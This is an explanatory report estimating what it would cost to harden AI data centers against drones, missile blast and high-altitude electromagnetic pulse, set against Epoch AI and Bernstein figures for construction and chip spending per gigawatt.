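# What it costs to harden AI data centers against attack, and who would pay

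## What hardening means and what a surface AI data center costs

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems, together with the equipment that powers and cools them. The biggest cloud and AI companies build very large sites, called hyperscale data centers, or pay others to build them. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will need about as much electricity as the city of Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. That is roughly a gigawatt, or a thousand megawatts.

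Hardening means building or altering a facility so that it keeps working after a physical or electromagnetic attack, or so that its owner can repair it. Armed forces have long hardened command posts and missile silos, and strikes on data centers in 2026 gave commercial owners a reason to ask what the same protection would cost them. A gigawatt of AI computing costs about $38 billion, including chips. Spending an extra $1 billion on concrete and steel would add about a twelfth to the cost of construction, but that is less than 4 percent of the spending on chips.

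### Threats and the measures against them

The cost of hardening a data center depends mostly on which attack the owner prepares for, because weapons do damage in different ways and few measures work against all of them.

Small drones, and fragments from explosions some distance away, mainly threaten equipment in the open. At a data center, this includes the cooling units, which have to stand outdoors to shed heat, the rows of backup generators and the substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists these as the features its analysts use to recognize a site in satellite images. A few kilograms of explosive can disable a chiller or a transformer without damaging any computers. Owners can put walls, steel screens or mesh around such equipment, space it more widely and keep spares, all without needing a different building.

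A cruise or ballistic missile with a conventional warhead typically carries a few hundred kilograms of explosive. A direct hit can wreck part of an ordinary hall, and a near miss can break walls and roof panels. Engineers describe the strength of a blast wave by its overpressure, the air pressure above normal, and design reinforced concrete walls, roofs and doors to withstand a stated amount. Protecting against a direct hit requires much thicker concrete or a layer of earth. One way to add that layer is cut-and-cover construction, in which the structure is built in an open pit and then covered with concrete and earth.

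Deep-penetrating bombs can defeat most such structures. The American GBU-57, which weighs about 13.6 tonnes, drives through many meters of soil, rock or concrete before it explodes. Depth in solid rock is the main protection, but an attacker can still target tunnel entrances, air shafts and power lines. Few states can deliver such weapons, so an owner who plans for them is in effect planning for war with a major military power.

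A nearby nuclear explosion also produces overpressure, but it lasts much longer than a conventional warhead's. The overpressure, heat, radiation and ground shock reach every building on the site. Designers therefore choose an overpressure that the structure must survive, which determines how close an explosion of a given size can be without destroying it. Heavy reinforcement or burial lets a structure survive a closer explosion, but no surface building survives a direct hit.

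A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which leaves buildings standing but drives damaging currents through cables and electronics over a very wide area. Thick concrete does little to stop it. Protection requires a closed metal enclosure, with filters or similar devices at each point of entry, where a cable, pipe, duct or door passes through the metal. A thin steel enclosure will not stop a warhead, so an owner who fears both missiles and HEMP has to pay for both kinds of protection, minus the cost of anything they can share.

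The owner must also choose the protected boundary, the line between the hardened equipment and the equipment left exposed. Hardening only the computer halls protects the chips, but the site stops if it loses power or cooling. Hardening everything keeps the site running but costs more, and the extra cost depends on how the data center's total cost is divided among its parts.

### What a gigawatt costs

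In November 2025 Epoch AI opened its Frontier Data Centers Hub, a public database of large AI sites. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion was for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including electrical and mechanical equipment, the building, labor and land. By December 2026 Epoch AI's documentation put the cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and network and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works.

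Most of this apparent price drop of about 14 percent probably comes from measuring cost per gigawatt of IT power instead of server power. Server power is what the AI servers draw. IT power is the power available to servers and network equipment together, and Epoch sets it at 1.14 times server power. If the 2025 estimate used "server power" in this narrow sense, dividing its $44 billion by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power ($26.3 billion for hardware and $12.3 billion for everything else), which almost exactly matches the newer estimate.

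Facility power is larger still, because it includes cooling and other overheads. By default, Epoch assumes it is 1.2 times IT power for hyperscale companies and 1.4 times for other operators. Engineers call this ratio peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. Both of Epoch's estimates come to about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Dividing a shield's price per megawatt of IT power by a construction cost per megawatt of facility power would overstate the shield's relative cost by 20 to 40 percent.

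Epoch AI's 2026 figures describe a typical American site, though some of the inputs are older. For the hardware, Epoch assumed Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips. For the building, it used a cost index from the consultancy Turner & Townsend, whose benchmark is an air-cooled data center of 30 to 50 megawatts, and added 7 to 10 percent for liquid cooling. Applying that benchmark to a gigawatt campus is a large extrapolation. Epoch then added the cost of substations, fiber links and land, using October 2024 prices for the land.

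The model also assumes that all power comes from the grid, but many new sites have their own power plants. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a study for Goldman Sachs, assumes that new power capacity costs $2,500 per kilowatt. At the study's 1.2 ratio of facility power to IT power, that adds $3 million per megawatt of IT power.

### Newer servers and dearer buildings

In October 2026, the brokerage Bernstein estimated a cost of $39.5 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after GB200 and the other Blackwell systems. *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网), breaks this into $26.8 billion for the racks and $12.7 billion for everything else. These figures are per gigawatt of facility power, which Bernstein puts at 1.15 times IT power. Per gigawatt of IT power, the estimate is about $45 billion, with $31 billion for racks and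 $15 billion for the rest (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding). That total is a fifth higher than Epoch's, and the split between racks and everything else is nearly the same.

The price of the hardware is far from settled. In June Bernstein estimated $47.3 billion on the same facility-power base, according to 卜's article on the news site Wallstreetcn, *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* It cut the estimate four months later, largely because it had lowered its assumptions about memory prices and storage. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August that the company's revenue opportunity per gigawatt had risen from about $25 billion with Grace Blackwell to about $40 billion with Vera Rubin, according to 鲍 (2026), in *英伟达电话会*. Whichever kind of gigawatt Huang meant, $40 billion exceeds what Bernstein allows for complete racks. If Huang is right, any given cost of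 hardening is smaller relative to the cost of the chips than Epoch's figures imply.

Construction prices vary widely by location. The real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield found that prices across the United States and Canada in 2026 ranged from $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt, without chips, and had risen an average of 21 percent since late 2024, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. CBRE, another property firm, gave an average of $14 million to $16 million in its *Midyear Outlook*. Lee and Greenbaum put traditional cloud facilities at roughly $10 million and the next generation of AI facilities at $15 million to $20 million, because denser racks need more elaborate cooling and power delivery. Property firms do not always specify which megawatt they mean, so these ranges are only a rough check. Even so, Epoch's $12 million looks somewhat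 low for a site that opens with the newest servers.

The building is a small part of the construction cost. Bernstein's $12.7 billion consists of $4.5 billion for land and buildings, $3.2 billion for power equipment, $1.8 billion for cooling and $3.2 billion for other electrical and mechanical equipment. Cushman & Wakefield instead attributes 21 percent of the cost to power infrastructure, 17 percent to the core and shell with sitework, 16 percent to contingencies and 7 percent to land. At Epoch's $12 million per megawatt, the 17 percent for shell and sitework is about $2 million per megawatt. The walls and roof, which blast engineers would strengthen first, account for about a twentieth of what an owner spends on a finished site.

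The chips also take up very little room. Bernstein counts about 3,557 Vera Rubin racks, at $7.5 million each, per gigawatt of facility power, or roughly 4,100 per gigawatt of IT power. A GB200 rack covers about half a square meter of floor, according to Epoch AI. If the newer racks are a similar size, those for a gigawatt of IT power, worth some $31 billion, would stand on about 2,000 square meters. Aisles, pipes and electrical gear need much more space than the racks do. Even so, an owner who wants to protect only the chips has a far smaller area to enclose than the whole campus, which at Abilene covers 3.5 square kilometers.

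### The baseline and the two ratios

All the comparisons that follow use Epoch's current estimate as their baseline, in 2026 dollars per megawatt of IT power. The split of the construction cost uses Bernstein's proportions, and the shell figure uses Cushman & Wakefield's.

| Part of an unhardened surface build | Million dollars per megawatt of IT power | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chip spending (servers and network) | 26 | 68% |
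| Construction without chips | 12 | 32% |
| – land and buildings (shell and sitework about 2) | 4.3 | 11% |
| – power equipment | 3.0 | 8% |
| – cooling | 1.7 | 4% |
| – other electrical and mechanical equipment | 3.0 | 8% |
| Total | 38 | 100% |

This report uses a ratio of 1.3 megawatts of facility power per megawatt of IT power, which Epoch AI gave as the typical value in 2025 and which is the midpoint of its present defaults. A site with one gigawatt of IT power thus needs a supply of 1.3 gigawatts and costs $38 billion, excluding any on-site power plants.

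Bernstein's higher figures fit the newest hardware better, but they became public through press reports and changed by billions of dollars within months. Epoch documents the components of its estimate and states the base it uses. Its lower figures also make any given hardening cost slightly larger relative to the cost of the data center, so if they are wrong, they probably make hardening look relatively more expensive than it is.

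The cost premium is the extra cost of a hardened facility over an unhardened surface facility with the same computing power. If a buried site needs more electricity for its cooling, the larger power supply belongs in the premium too. Two ratios put the premium in proportion:

(a) premium per megawatt ÷ construction cost per megawatt without chips

(b) premium per megawatt ÷ chip spending per megawatt

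If stronger walls and a stronger roof double the cost of the shell, from $2 million to $4 million per megawatt, the premium is $2 million per megawatt. Ratio (a) is then 2 ÷ 12, or 17 percent, and ratio (b) is 2 ÷ 26, or just under 8 percent. With Bernstein's converted figures, the same premium gives 14 percent and between 6 and 7 percent. The cost of the shell alone rises by 100 percent. Percentages from military and civil engineering need care because they usually refer to the cost of a building, and few buildings hold contents as expensive as these.

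Ratio (a) matters most to whoever finances the construction, since a developer often pays for the building while a tenant supplies the chips. Ratio (b) compares the price of protection with the value of what it protects. It includes only upfront costs and doesn't account for how long each part lasts. Lee and Greenbaum put the useful life of AI chips at four to six years and that of data center buildings at about twenty, so one hardened shell could protect three or more successive sets of chips if later generations of servers still fit inside it.

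## Shielding a data center against electromagnetic pulse

Shielding the servers of a new AI site against high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) would cost roughly $0.4 million to $1.5 million per megawatt of IT power, by the estimate below. That is about 3% to 13% of the $12 million baseline for construction, or 1% to 4% of the $38 million total with chips. The range is wide mostly because a shield around the whole building needs about eight times as much steel as one around the computer halls.

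### How the pulse reaches the equipment

Engineers divide HEMP into three phases, which reach equipment by different routes.

The first phase, E1, lasts about a microsecond. Radiation from the explosion strikes the atmosphere and produces an intense field at frequencies from 1 megahertz to several hundred megahertz, according to the US National Coordinating Center for Communications' *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019). The field passes through ordinary walls and acts on circuits directly. It also drives currents through cables into the equipment at either end. Makers generally design IT equipment to withstand 10 volts per meter, while an EMP exceeds 10,000, according to the trade magazine Interference Technology. Reducing a field from 10,000 volts per meter to 10, a factor of 1,000, takes 60 decibels of shielding.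 This figure is only a guide, because equipment may survive a field stronger than it was designed for.

E2 lasts up to about a second and resembles the field from a nearby lightning strike. Ordinary surge protection helps against it, and most devices that stop E1 also stop E2.

E3 lasts from seconds to minutes. The expanding fireball pushes the Earth's magnetic field aside, and heated, electrically charged air then rises across the field. The resulting slow changes in the field drive hundreds to thousands of amperes of nearly direct current through long power and communication lines, according to WBDG, a reference site on building design. The current overheats the cores and windings of transformers. The wiring inside a data center is too short to pick up much of E3, so E3 affects the servers mainly by cutting off their power.

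Longer lines collect more energy from an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), according to Senate testimony by George Baker, who managed the development of the Pentagon's EMP standards (Baker 2019, *Testimony of Dr. George H. Baker*). ATIS, a telecommunications standards body, therefore ranks the pulse that arrives along wires above the one that arrives through the air. Building materials weaken the field in the air, but a current on a power line hardly weakens at all. ATIS's *EMP/HEMP Resilience* advises owners who can afford only one kind of protection to protect against the pulse on the wires. Lightning arresters alone react too slowly, because the current from a high-altitude EMP (HEMP) peaks nearly 100 times faster than lightning.

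### What the military standard requires

The strictest public specification is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-188-125-1* (1998), which covers fixed ground facilities, such as command posts, where even a momentary upset could abort the mission. Distribution of the March 2021 revision is controlled, according to GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *MIL-STD-188-125-1A* (2021). *Nuclear Environments and Effects Standards* (Scott and Rooney, 2018), which predates the revision's release, outlined changes to the layout of the protection, the test methods and a few pass/fail criteria, so the 1998 text is still a reasonable basis for a rough cost estimate.

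The main protection is a continuous metal enclosure, usually steel or copper, with closed seams on the walls, ceiling and floor. WBDG gives the minimum attenuation as 80 decibels, which would reduce a field of 10,000 volts per meter outside to 1 volt per meter inside. Equipment inside the shield needs no special resistance to HEMP, so an AI company could install the same servers there as anywhere else.

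Each point of entry needs its own treatment:

- **Power lines** pass through filters and surge arresters. Engineers test these by injecting a pulse of 2,500 amperes into each wire, of which no more than 10 may remain on the inside. The devices must also survive a slower pulse of 250 amperes and one that lasts 20 seconds or more. The last 16 meters of a commercial feeder must run underground, and designers should aim for no more than two such feeders.
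- **Pipes and air ducts** pass through metal tubes, or grids of small tubes, that are too narrow for the pulse's radio waves to travel along. The tubes must block everything below 1.5 gigahertz. For a round, air-filled tube this means a diameter of at most about 12 centimeters (1.84 × the speed of light ÷ (π × the frequency)).
- **Standard voice and data lines** change to optical fiber before they reach the shield, because glass carries no current.
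- **Entrances** have two shielded doors with an interlock that keeps at least one of them closed. A long metal corridor can do part of the work of the doors.

The facility must also be able to carry out its mission without the public grid, on separately protected generators. Equipment that cannot work inside the shield, such as evaporative coolers, needs separate protective measures. This is a large demand for an AI site because the generators, substation and cooling units all stand outdoors. The estimates in this section exclude that equipment.

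Contractors test the shield once all related construction work is complete, then fix every defect and retest. After the owner has installed the equipment and switched it on, engineers test again by exposing the facility to radio waves, injecting pulses into its cables and checking whether anything fails.

The shield needs inspection and repair for as long as the building operates. Steel corrodes, the metal contacts around doors wear out, and a forklift or a misplaced drill can open a hole that nobody notices in normal operation. Any new point of entry requires another test of the area around it. This requirement is harder to meet in an AI hall than in a command post, because the hall's owner replaces the chips every four to six years and may need new pipes and power lines each time.

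### What a shield cost in 1980

The most detailed public price comes from *Cost Assessment for Shielding of C3 Type Facilities*, a 1980 report by the IIT Research Institute for the US Defense Nuclear Agency. The institute's engineers designed shields for a one-story concrete command center 60 feet wide, 200 feet long and 20 feet high, then priced the steel, welding and doors at Chicago rates of December 1979.

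An all-welded shield for a new building came to slightly over $1 million, about twice the cost of the building. The figure appears to include $186,000 for quality control, testing and upkeep over 20 years. It excludes architects' and engineers' fees, the filters and surge arresters in the vault where cables enter, and a full-strength pulse test, which the institute put at about $500,000 in 1975 prices.

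Adding a shield to an existing building cost about 50 percent more if builders first removed the interior walls, and about twice as much if they kept them, because the steel had to cover both sides of every wall. These figures apply if builders can empty the building and replace its ventilation, wiring and plumbing. A working data center would also be unable to use its chips during the work.

The institute planned to price shields of three strengths, 30, 60 and 100 decibels, but found that a weaker welded shield would save nothing. This was because the thinnest sheet that workers could practically weld on site, 0.12 inches (3 millimeters) thick, was already enough for 100 decibels. Much of the cost was in the welding. A rougher design, which fastened thinner sheets with steel pins and sealed the seams with sprayed zinc, came to $525,000, about half as much as the welded shield, but nobody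 had tested how well such a building would block a pulse.

### From the command center to an AI building

The floor, ceiling and four walls of the command center add up to 34,400 square feet:

2 × (60 × 200) + 2 × (60 + 200) × 20 = 34,400

Dividing a little over $1 million by this area gives about $30 per square foot. General construction costs in the United States are now roughly four and a half times what they were at the end of 1979, by measures such as Engineering News-Record's construction cost index. At that multiple, the shield would cost about $135 per square foot in 2026. A multiple of 4 would give $120, and a multiple of 6 would give $180. The higher figure is possible because data center construction costs have recently risen much faster than general construction costs.

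The Stargate campus in Abilene can be used to estimate the area of shield needed per megawatt. Its developer, Crusoe, announced in 2025 that eight buildings with about 4 million square feet of floor would share 1.2 gigawatts. An average building there has 500,000 square feet and 150 megawatts of facility power, or about 115 megawatts of IT power at a facility-to-IT ratio of 1.3. If it has one story and measures 500 by 1,000 by 30 feet, a complete shield covers about 1.09 million square feet. Each megawatt of IT power therefore needs roughly 9,400 square feet of shield, which costs about $1.3 million.

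An owner could instead enclose only the computer halls. The newest racks take up little more than 20 square feet per megawatt. If aisles, network racks and cooling equipment bring this to 500 square feet, a 100-megawatt hall would measure 200 by 250 feet. At 20 feet high, it would need 118,000 square feet of shield. This is about 1,200 square feet per megawatt, which would cost $0.16 million.

Both versions need protection where power and cooling enter. A megawatt of IT power at this site requires 1.3 megawatts of supply, which at 480 volts means about 1,600 amperes in each phase. Filters on the power lines must carry that current continuously and still stop a pulse that rises in billionths of a second. At 34,500 volts the current is only 22 amperes, so the site would need far fewer or smaller conductors, but their filters would need much heavier insulation.

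Cooling is also difficult because the water pipes have to pass through the shield. Removing a megawatt of heat takes about 24 liters of water per second if the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius, which is about what one 12-centimeter tube can carry at 2.5 meters per second. A building with 115 megawatts of IT power would need about 115 tubes in each direction, while the military standard recommends fewer than 20 pipe entries in total. Larger pipes with a metal grid inside can solve this, but the grid adds resistance to the flow. The openings in the grid may also have to be much narrower than 12 centimeters, because an opening filled with water lets through lower frequencies than one filled with air.

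The table includes $0.2 million per megawatt for filters, arresters, pipes and ducts. This figure is an assumption, not based on a price list, and is the weakest in the estimate. If the true cost were three times as high, both totals would rise by $0.4 million per megawatt, which would double the cost of protecting only the halls.

| Per megawatt of IT power, 2026 dollars | Whole building | Computer halls only |
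|---|---|---|
| Shield area | 9,400 square feet | 1,200 square feet |
| Shield at $135 per square foot | $1.3 million | $0.16 million |
| Filters, arresters, pipes and ducts (assumed) | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Total | $1.5 million | $0.4 million |
| Share of construction cost without chips | 12% | 3% |
| Share of chip spending | 6% | 1.4% |
| Share of both together | 4% | 1% |

For a gigawatt of IT power, the totals are about $1.5 billion and $0.4 billion.

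A much larger shield also has far more seams to test. The institute's pinned design had 21,000 feet of seams. With sheets of the same size, a building like those at Abilene would have about 125 miles of them. The standard leak test of the time required three passes along each seam at a foot per second or slower, so scanning them all would take more than 550 hours. Large buildings need fewer corners and doors for their size, though, and modern prefabricated panels reduce welding on site.

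*Case Study*, by the manufacturer ETS-Lindgren, describes a completed two-story building for a public utility in Texas, with about 84,000 square feet of floor and a 6.5-megawatt power supply. The building combines steel-clad wall panels with a welded steel floor, and the company reports that tests confirmed the military level of shielding. If the building is roughly square and 30 feet high, its shield covers about 109,000 square feet, a tenth of what the AI building would need. But it has far more shield per megawatt, and at $135 per square foot the shield would cost over $2 million per megawatt of supply. The high density of AI computing therefore makes it unusually cheap to enclose per megawatt.

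### Comparing the estimate with published percentages

The National Coordinating Center for Communications sorts protection into four levels by how long an outage the owner can accept. Level 1 relies on cheap precautions, such as unplugging spare equipment. Level 2, for outages of hours, adds EMP-rated surge protectors and optical fiber. Level 3, for outages of minutes, calls for at least 30 decibels of shielding. Level 4, for outages of only seconds, follows the military standards, with at least 80 decibels. The coordinating center expects even the most expensive Level 4 protection to add 1 to 5 percent to "overall new system costs" and puts Level 3 at "far less than 1%" for many sites.

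BEST EMP Solutions' *Costs for Hardening against Attacks*, an extract on a vendor's website, cites higher figures from two engineers' talks. In 2015, William Radasky put the cost at 3 to 4 percent for new construction and 10 to 20 percent for existing facilities. In 2020, B. Piemonte put it at 5 to 10 percent for new construction and more than 30 percent for existing facilities. Baker told the Senate that protection adds 2 to 5 percent to the cost of a new microgrid, a small local power network, and that retrofits cost ten times as much.

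These figures are less independent than they look, because Baker and Radasky were also the main authors of the center's guidelines. None of the percentages comes with a full account of what the "system" includes, and for an AI data center this makes a threefold difference:

| Estimate for new construction | Percentage | Million dollars per megawatt if the system includes chips | Million dollars per megawatt if it does not |
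|---|---|---|---|
| National Coordinating Center for Communications, Level 4 | 1–5% | 0.4–1.9 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Radasky, cited by BEST EMP Solutions | 3–4% | 1.1–1.5 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Piemonte, cited by BEST EMP Solutions | 5–10% | 1.9–3.8 | 0.6–1.2 |

The estimate of $0.4 million to $1.5 million fits the center's percentage range if the system's cost includes the chips. If it does not, only a shield around the computer halls fits, and shielding the whole building costs more than twice the upper limit. The match with chips included is partly luck, because the price of a shield depends on its area and on what passes through it, not on the price of the equipment inside. An owner should base the estimate on the area to be shielded and the electrical current that must enter it, and use the percentages only as a check.

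EMP protection added far more to the cost of one commercial project. Data Center Knowledge's *Can Space Weather Kill the Cloud?* reports that Rich Banta's company redesigned a data center for EMP protection just before construction began, which added about 60 percent to the cost and 12 months to the schedule. If the project's cost excluded servers, an equivalent increase on Epoch AI's construction figure would be more than $7 million per megawatt. Some of the difference probably comes from the late change and from lower computing density, which requires more shielding per megawatt. The redesign may also have covered generators and cooling. Even so, the project is a reason not to treat the lower percentages as quotes.

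There are few other projects to learn from. In 2019 Baker could name three civilian data centers with any EMP protection. One belonged to an insurance company in Indiana, and the other two, in Minneapolis and Pennsylvania, had each protected only a small space. *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers*, Davis's report for the Uptime Institute, found that most operators neither protect against EMP nor include it in their risk assessments.

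### Does AI training need the military level?

Command posts need Level 4 because losing communication for a few seconds could matter in a nuclear war. A training run can tolerate an interruption because developers periodically save its state in checkpoints and restart from the latest one when hardware fails. If a pulse crashed every server but damaged none, the developer would lose the work since the last checkpoint and the time needed to restart.

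Chip prices give a rough measure of that loss. If $26 million of chips per megawatt lasts five years, each idle day wastes about $14,000 per megawatt. A month wastes about $0.4 million, whereas destroying the chips costs the full $26 million. Nearly all the value of a shield therefore lies in preventing permanent damage. After a HEMP attack the grid might be down for weeks, so a site without its own protected power would gain little from keeping its servers running through the pulse.

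ATIS reaches the same conclusion for civilian infrastructure in general. It considers disruption acceptable but damage unacceptable, rejects the military standard as unnecessary for commercial telecommunications, and recommends 40 decibels of shielding. This could save a substantial amount through cheaper joints and simpler testing, but not through thinner steel, which the IIT Research Institute found impractical to weld. If sheets without welded seams still cost half as much as those with them, the cost of shielding the whole building would fall from $1.5 million to about $0.8 million per megawatt. The cost of shielding only the halls would fall less, from about $0.36 million to $0.28 million per megawatt, because the filters would still be necessary.

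The weaker shield might not protect the servers. With 40 decibels of shielding, an outside field of 10,000 volts per meter is reduced to 100 inside, and with 30 decibels it is reduced to about 300. Both are far above the 10 volts per meter that IT equipment generally withstands. The servers might crash and recover, or some might burn out. ATIS advises owners to find out at what level their equipment suffers damage, which for an AI company could mean exposing a working rack to a simulated pulse. The test might destroy a rack worth $7.5 million, but it could show whether a gigawatt site needs to spend an additional $600 million or so on a welded shield around the whole building.

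Until such results exist, the best-supported choice for a training site is to put good filters on the power lines, use fiber for data, and enclose the computer halls. When only the halls are enclosed, military-level shielding costs about $0.1 million more per megawatt than civilian-level shielding, so there is little reason to accept the weaker shield. The case for the civilian level is much stronger for an owner who wants to enclose whole buildings.

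### Does burial replace the shield?

Earth and rock do weaken radio waves, but less than one might expect. In conductive ground, a field loses about 8.7 decibels over each "skin depth," which in meters is approximately:

503 × √(resistivity in ohm-meters ÷ frequency in hertz)

For moist soil with an assumed resistivity of 100 ohm-meters, the skin depth at 1 megahertz is about 5 meters. A 3-meter cover, typical of an earth-covered structure, therefore weakens the pulse by only about 5 decibels at that frequency. Limestone at an assumed 1,000 ohm-meters conducts less, so it absorbs less per meter. Nearly 70 meters of it would remove 30 to 40 decibels at the frequencies of E1, but less than 4 decibels at 10 kilohertz. Actual rock varies enormously, and dry rock could provide much less shielding.

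A shallow cover therefore saves almost nothing. A deep site in favorable rock might approach the 40 decibels that ATIS recommends but would still fall far short of the military level. The case for building underground is weakened further because air shafts, metal pipes and power cables lead into the tunnels from the surface. The currents on those cables are the larger threat, and rock does not filter them. An underground data center needs roughly the same filters as one on the surface and can at most use a lighter shield. The blog post *Data Centers*, by a former builder of high-security facilities, describes a data center 225 feet down in limestone that also had EMP shielding.

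### What a security standard might already pay for

Some AI companies may build much of the shield to guard against spying rather than electromagnetic pulse. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a spy with a sensitive receiver can record and interpret, and a metal enclosure blocks signals in both directions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a voluntary draft standard for protecting the most advanced AI models against theft by the most capable states. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, the highest in a scheme from the research organization RAND. The draft is intended to help companies reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

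All SL5 computers would be in "Red Zones," which have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, protected where pipes, ducts and cables pass through. Red Zones also need radio-frequency shielding, conditioned power lines and entrances with interlocking doors. Servers with direct access to a protected model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would be in shielded racks that meet the US National Security Agency's NSA 94-106 specification. The chips in a large training run work directly on the weights, so this rule could cover most of the chips on a site.

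Shielding against signal leaks overlaps considerably with HEMP protection. The Department of Defense notes in its standard that the same barrier can serve both purposes, and ETS-Lindgren sells enclosures that it rates for both NSA 94-106 and MIL-STD-188-125. But the SL5 facility rules do not require HEMP protection. A power filter that keeps faint signals from leaking out may fail when hit by a 2,500-ampere pulse from outside, and the rules do not require the pulse tests that would reveal this.

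A company that already plans to meet SL5 could therefore count most of the shield around its halls, about $0.16 million per megawatt, as a security expense. HEMP protection would then add mainly the cost of the stronger filters and the tests, plus whatever the owner spends on outdoor equipment. The company saves this money only if it orders the SL5 and HEMP work together. Thiergart and colleagues put facility construction first in their draft because companies cannot add it at short notice, and the 1980 retrofit prices are another reason to build the shield at the start.

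## Blast-resistant buildings above ground

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The attacks damaged the buildings, interrupted power and triggered fire suppression systems, whose water caused more damage. Six months later Amazon concluded that it could not restore data held only at two of the sites. In October Ukrainian drones disabled three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex.

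A concrete shell that protects a whole AI building from such drones would cost very roughly $1.5 million per megawatt of IT power, by the estimate below, or about an eighth of the construction cost. Protecting only the computer halls would cost about $0.2 million per megawatt. Protection against missiles might cost five times as much. Ukraine has tried to build missile protection for its power grid but had not completed any by October 2025.

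### What an explosion does to a steel hall

Many data halls have a light steel frame, thin wall panels and a wide, flat roof. Engineers design the panels for wind, which exerts perhaps 30 pounds per square foot in a severe storm. A blast overpressure of 1 pound per square inch equals 144 pounds per square foot, and the pressure at least doubles on a wall that faces the explosion because the wave reflects off it. The panels buckle or tear away, and the blast reaches the servers.

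The blast from a conventional warhead pushes on a wall for only milliseconds. A heavy wall hardly starts to move in that time, so both its mass and its strength protect the interior, whereas a thin panel has too little mass to help.

The warhead's casing also breaks into fragments that can fly faster than rifle bullets. They pass through sheet steel even at distances where the blast would leave the frame standing, and they can hit servers and, in a liquid-cooled hall, cut coolant pipes. Concrete stops fragments but creates another hazard, called spall. The shock travels through the wall, reflects from the inner face and throws chunks of concrete into the room, even if no hole opens.

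If a warhead breaks through the roof before it explodes, the walls confine the hot gas. The pressure then lasts much longer than it would in the open and pushes on every surface in the room.

### Distance, mass, screens and inner walls

The *DoD Security Engineering Facilities Planning Manual* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2008) is the most detailed public guide to these costs. It covers six types of building. The closest to a data hall is the "special structure," which has high ceilings and long spans.

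Distance is the cheapest protection against a truck bomb, since a fence and a guarded gate can keep trucks away. Peak pressure depends on the distance divided by the cube root of the explosive's weight, so eight times as much explosive produces the same peak pressure twice as far away. In practice the necessary distance grows faster, because a larger blast also lasts longer. At the manual's medium level of protection, a special structure can use its lightest type of door if 25 kilograms of TNT explode at least 21 meters away, 100 kilograms at least 49 meters away, or 2,000 kilograms at least 251 meters away. The Abilene campus has room for such distances, but a fence can't keep out drones and missiles.

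Designers rely on mass to protect against weapons that arrive through the air. The manual's cost model uses 20 centimeters of lightly reinforced concrete block for a mortar bomb that lands 5 meters from the wall, and 1.4 meters of reinforced concrete for a rocket that explodes almost in contact with the wall.

Roofs need a different solution, because a shell is as likely to land on the building as beside it. Designers can put an ordinary "sacrificial" roof 2 to 4 meters above a concrete one. The shell explodes on the upper roof, and the lower roof has to resist only what crosses the gap. A layer of rigid insulation in the upper roof helps set off shells whose fuses are recessed in the nose.

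Screens work on the same principle. The U.S. Department of Defense uses them against antitank rounds, which project a narrow jet of metal that weakens with distance. Many small attack drones carry the same kind of warhead, so a screen at the right distance can also protect a wall from these drones.

Inner walls limit the damage when a weapon gets through. To contain 25 kilograms of TNT in a loading dock, the manual specifies concrete walls 41 to 81 centimeters thick, with one outer wall deliberately weak so that the gas can escape. An AI company could divide its halls in a similar way. A 100-megawatt hall of 200 by 250 feet, the size assumed for the electromagnetic shield, would hold $2.6 billion of chips. Two crossing walls, 60 centimeters thick and 20 feet high, would divide it into four rooms with $650 million of chips in each. The walls would take about 500 cubic meters of concrete and,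 at an assumed $1,500 per cubic meter including reinforcement and formwork, would cost $0.75 million, or less than $10,000 per megawatt. Few other measures reduce the largest possible loss for so little money, even though blast doors and seals around pipes would add to the cost. The walls would also have to meet a strong roof, or the blast would pass over them, and they would need to be much thicker to contain a missile warhead of several hundred kilograms.

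### What each threat adds to the cost

The manual gives each cost increase as a percentage of the building's ordinary cost. The table below therefore applies these percentages to the cost of the shell and sitework, about $2 million per megawatt, not the full $12 million construction cost.

| Design threat for a special structure | Where it explodes | Increase in building cost | Million dollars per megawatt of IT power |
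|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kg of TNT | 50 meters away | 5% | 0.1 |
| 100 kg of TNT | 10 meters away | 26% | 0.5 |
| 2,000 kg of TNT | 25 meters away | 39% | 0.8 |
| 82 mm mortar bomb | On the roof, or from 5 meters away to near contact with a wall | 18–23% | 0.4–0.5 |
| Rocket | Same as for the mortar bomb | 19–34% | 0.4–0.7 |
| Improvised mortar | On the roof, or 2 to 5 meters from a wall | 25–28% | 0.5–0.6 |
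| Antitank weapon | On the walls or roof | 26% | 0.5 |

The TNT figures assume a medium level of protection, at which the building may suffer some damage. The mortar and rocket figures range from a low level, at which the wall may start to give way, to a high level, at which it only begins to spall. The manual gives no price for the high level against improvised mortars because the Department considers that level impractical for conventional buildings.

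Cost rises in steps because a wall, door or roof that falls short of the requirement has to be swapped for a heavier type. Designing for 100 kilograms of TNT at 48 meters instead of 50 raises the added cost from 5 to 12 percent, because the building then needs stronger doors. For rockets, the largest step is from the medium to the high level, where the concrete walls go from 30 centimeters thick to 1.4 meters.

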